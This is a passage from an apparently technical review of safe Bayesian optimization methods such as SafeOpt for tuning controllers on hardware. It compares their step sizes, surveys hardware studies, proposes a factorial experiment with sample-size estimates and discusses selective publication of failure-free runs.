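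After one noiseless trial, the squared-exponential kernel allows a step of up to ℓ√(−ln(1 − γ²)). This matches SafeOpt's first step from a seed y prior standard deviations above the threshold when γ = y/√(y² + β²). For y = 1 and β = 2, this gives γ = 0.45. The two methods differ when the margin changes:

| Margin of the tried setting, in prior standard deviations | Longest step, SafeOpt with β = 2 | Longest step, cautious search with γ = 0.45 |
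|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 lengthscales | 0.47 lengthscales |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.47 |

Unlike the cautious search, SafeOpt slows down as it approaches the threshold. An experiment that matched their first steps could therefore measure the value of taking the threshold into account. Comparing SafeOpt at β = 2 with SafeOpt at a valid β would then measure what the proven confidence width adds.

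Fröhlich and colleagues tested their cautious search method on a Furuta pendulum. They trained a small neural network in simulation to balance the pole, then tuned the weights of its last layer on the hardware. Each trial ended after 20 seconds or when the pole tipped over. Over ten repetitions, their method consistently beat CMA-ES, an evolutionary method also used in the accelerator tests, on both the average reward during learning and the final result. Both methods started from the same policy, so the good start alone cannot explain the difference.

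The experiment did not test SafeOpt, and it measured caution by average reward rather than by counting falls. It is evidence that staying close to known settings works well on hardware, but it cannot show whether a proven bound would have worked better. Fröhlich and colleagues do give a worst-case limit on how much the reward can drop in one step. That limit depends on a Lipschitz constant estimated from the data, and they warn that underestimating the constant can invalidate the limit.

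Crash-aware search is a different kind of control because it allows some failures and learns from them. The method in *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* uses continuous measurements from successful trials, records only that the other trials failed, and learns where the safety limit is as it goes. For the jumping robot, a failure was undesirable but not catastrophic. According to the 2024 survey *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, the search tuned how stiffly the joints followed a planned trajectory. On a robot that can survive failures, comparing SafeOpt with this method would show how many failures SafeOpt avoids and how much performance it gives up.

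### Comparisons on hardware

Many of the published runs at β = 2 were cautious searches that started from a safe seed and had no proven bound. They have no matching run with a valid β. In the proton accelerator's low-intensity test, safe search at β = 1 had no violations, so a proven bound could not have reduced the number.

Among recent hardware studies, *Performance-driven Constrained Optimal Auto-Tuner for MPC* by Gassol Puigjaner, Prajapat and colleagues (2025) comes closest to testing the theory. Their algorithm tunes the planner of a 1:28-scale remote-controlled race car. It defines a safe set in much the same way as the original SafeOpt, but explores only towards a promising goal instead of mapping the whole safe region. They take β from a theoretical formula, which still contains a norm bound, and report fewer constraint violations than with the comparison methods.

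That result favours their algorithm as a whole but does not isolate the formula's effect, since the goal-directed search also changes which settings the car tries. Violations in this study are also mild. The constraint is on performance, for example a maximum lap time, and Gassol Puigjaner and colleagues want to avoid wasting trials on a car that crawls or stops.

Other teams, such as Widmer and colleagues, compare methods in simulation and use the hardware only for a demonstration. In *A Safe Bayesian Optimization Algorithm for Tuning the Optical Synchronization System* (2023), Lübsen, Schütte and colleagues compared methods on a simulation of the laser timing system at the European XFEL, a large X-ray laser in Germany, and then demonstrated their own method on a laboratory system. They say that most earlier applications of safe Bayesian optimization to safety-critical systems had also been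 in simulation.

This division of labour is sensible when machine time is expensive, but it often leaves the failure-free hardware runs without a baseline for comparison. Stenger and colleagues, who reviewed 110 hardware studies of Bayesian optimization in control and robotics, call the lack of standard benchmark problems a significant gap. They have started a small benchmark suite, TuneControl, to make direct comparisons easier.

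### An experiment that separates the ingredients

A team could separate the main ingredients by giving each one a cautious and a bolder setting:

| Ingredient | Cautious setting | Bolder setting |
|---|---|---|
| Safe seed | Well above the threshold | Barely above it |
| Kernel | Half the lengthscale that a simulator suggests | Twice that lengthscale |
| β | From the formula, with a norm bound estimated in the simulator | 2 |
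| Constraint | A limit well short of a fall | A limit close to a fall |

Testing four ingredients at two settings each gives 16 combinations. Running all of them is better than changing one ingredient at a time, because ingredients can duplicate each other's protection. Fewer runs are also needed, because each one contributes to all four comparisons. The search range, the backup and the number of trials per run should stay the same across all combinations.

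The team has to measure the same outcome in every run, for example whether the joint error exceeds one fixed reference limit. If the team counted violations of whichever constraint the algorithm had in that run, a looser constraint could appear safer just because it forbids less. The team should also record how far each search moved from its seed.

The number of runs depends on how often violations occur. The figures below give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level:

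| Runs with a violation, bolder setting | Runs with a violation, cautious setting | Runs needed at each setting | Total, spread evenly over 16 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 20 | 48 |
| 20% | 5% | 76 | 160 |
| 10% | 1% | 100 | 208 |
| 4% | 1% | 424 | 848 |

At 50 trials per run and one trial a minute, 208 runs would take about 173 hours and 848 runs about 707 hours. The last row is probably the most realistic for β, because in the simulations by Fiedler and colleagues, SafeOpt at β = 2 broke the constraint in about 4% of runs on average. Testing whether one ingredient's effect depends on another would take about four times as many runs for a difference of the same size.

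Few teams would run a walking robot for that long, but they could run a pendulum or a small quadcopter. The team can also choose a reference limit that the machine often crosses without damage, which raises the violation rate and so reduces the number of runs needed. A simulator can first identify the combinations worth testing on hardware. Widmer and colleagues have published their code with a pendulum example that lets the user choose the rule for selecting trials, so a small version of the experiment would need little new software.

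Once the team knows which ingredients matter, it can hold them fixed and compare search rules from the same seed. The arms would be SafeOpt with a valid β, SafeOpt with β = 2, and the cautious search of Fröhlich and colleagues with a matched first step. A useful fourth arm would be the Lipschitz-only method that Menn and colleagues used on a car, because its safety rule does not depend on β. With 100 runs per arm, the comparison could distinguish a 10% failure rate from a 1% failure rate for any one pair of methods.

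Teams that kept detailed logs can learn about β without new trials. The ratio (μ − h)/σ, calculated from the model's predictions just before a trial, is the largest β at which the model would still have classed that setting as safe. If the lowest ratio in a run was 14, every trial would have passed the safety test at β = 12, even if the software used 2. Teams can also check how many standard deviations each result was from its prediction. If no result was more than one standard deviation below its prediction, the run was not a hard test of its bounds, at least at the settings it tried.

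### Selective publication

The clean record across papers also depends on which runs teams publish. Suppose each repetition has a 20% chance of a violation and each team runs three. About half the teams (0.8³, or 51%) will have a clean record by luck. If all of those teams publish but only a quarter of the others do, 19% of published experiments will contain a violation, compared with 49% of all experiments.

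Selection can also happen inside a project. A team whose robot breaks a constraint may shorten the lengthscale, tighten a limit and start again. This is good engineering and may make the final configuration safer. But if the paper describes only the final runs, readers can't tell how many attempts it took to get them, and the usual confidence limits no longer apply.

Teams in this field do publish failures, but often ones that support the paper's argument. The quadrotor crash showed why the drone needed a rotation limit, and the crashes of ordinary SafeOpt on the small quadcopter were evidence for resetting to a backup. The accelerator team's report is more reassuring because one of the interlocks it describes happened during the team's own safe search.

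Nobody can estimate the size of this effect from published papers, because they don't report abandoned runs. A team could make a failure-free record more informative by announcing the settings, number of repetitions and stopping rule before the first trial, and by committing to publish the result either way.
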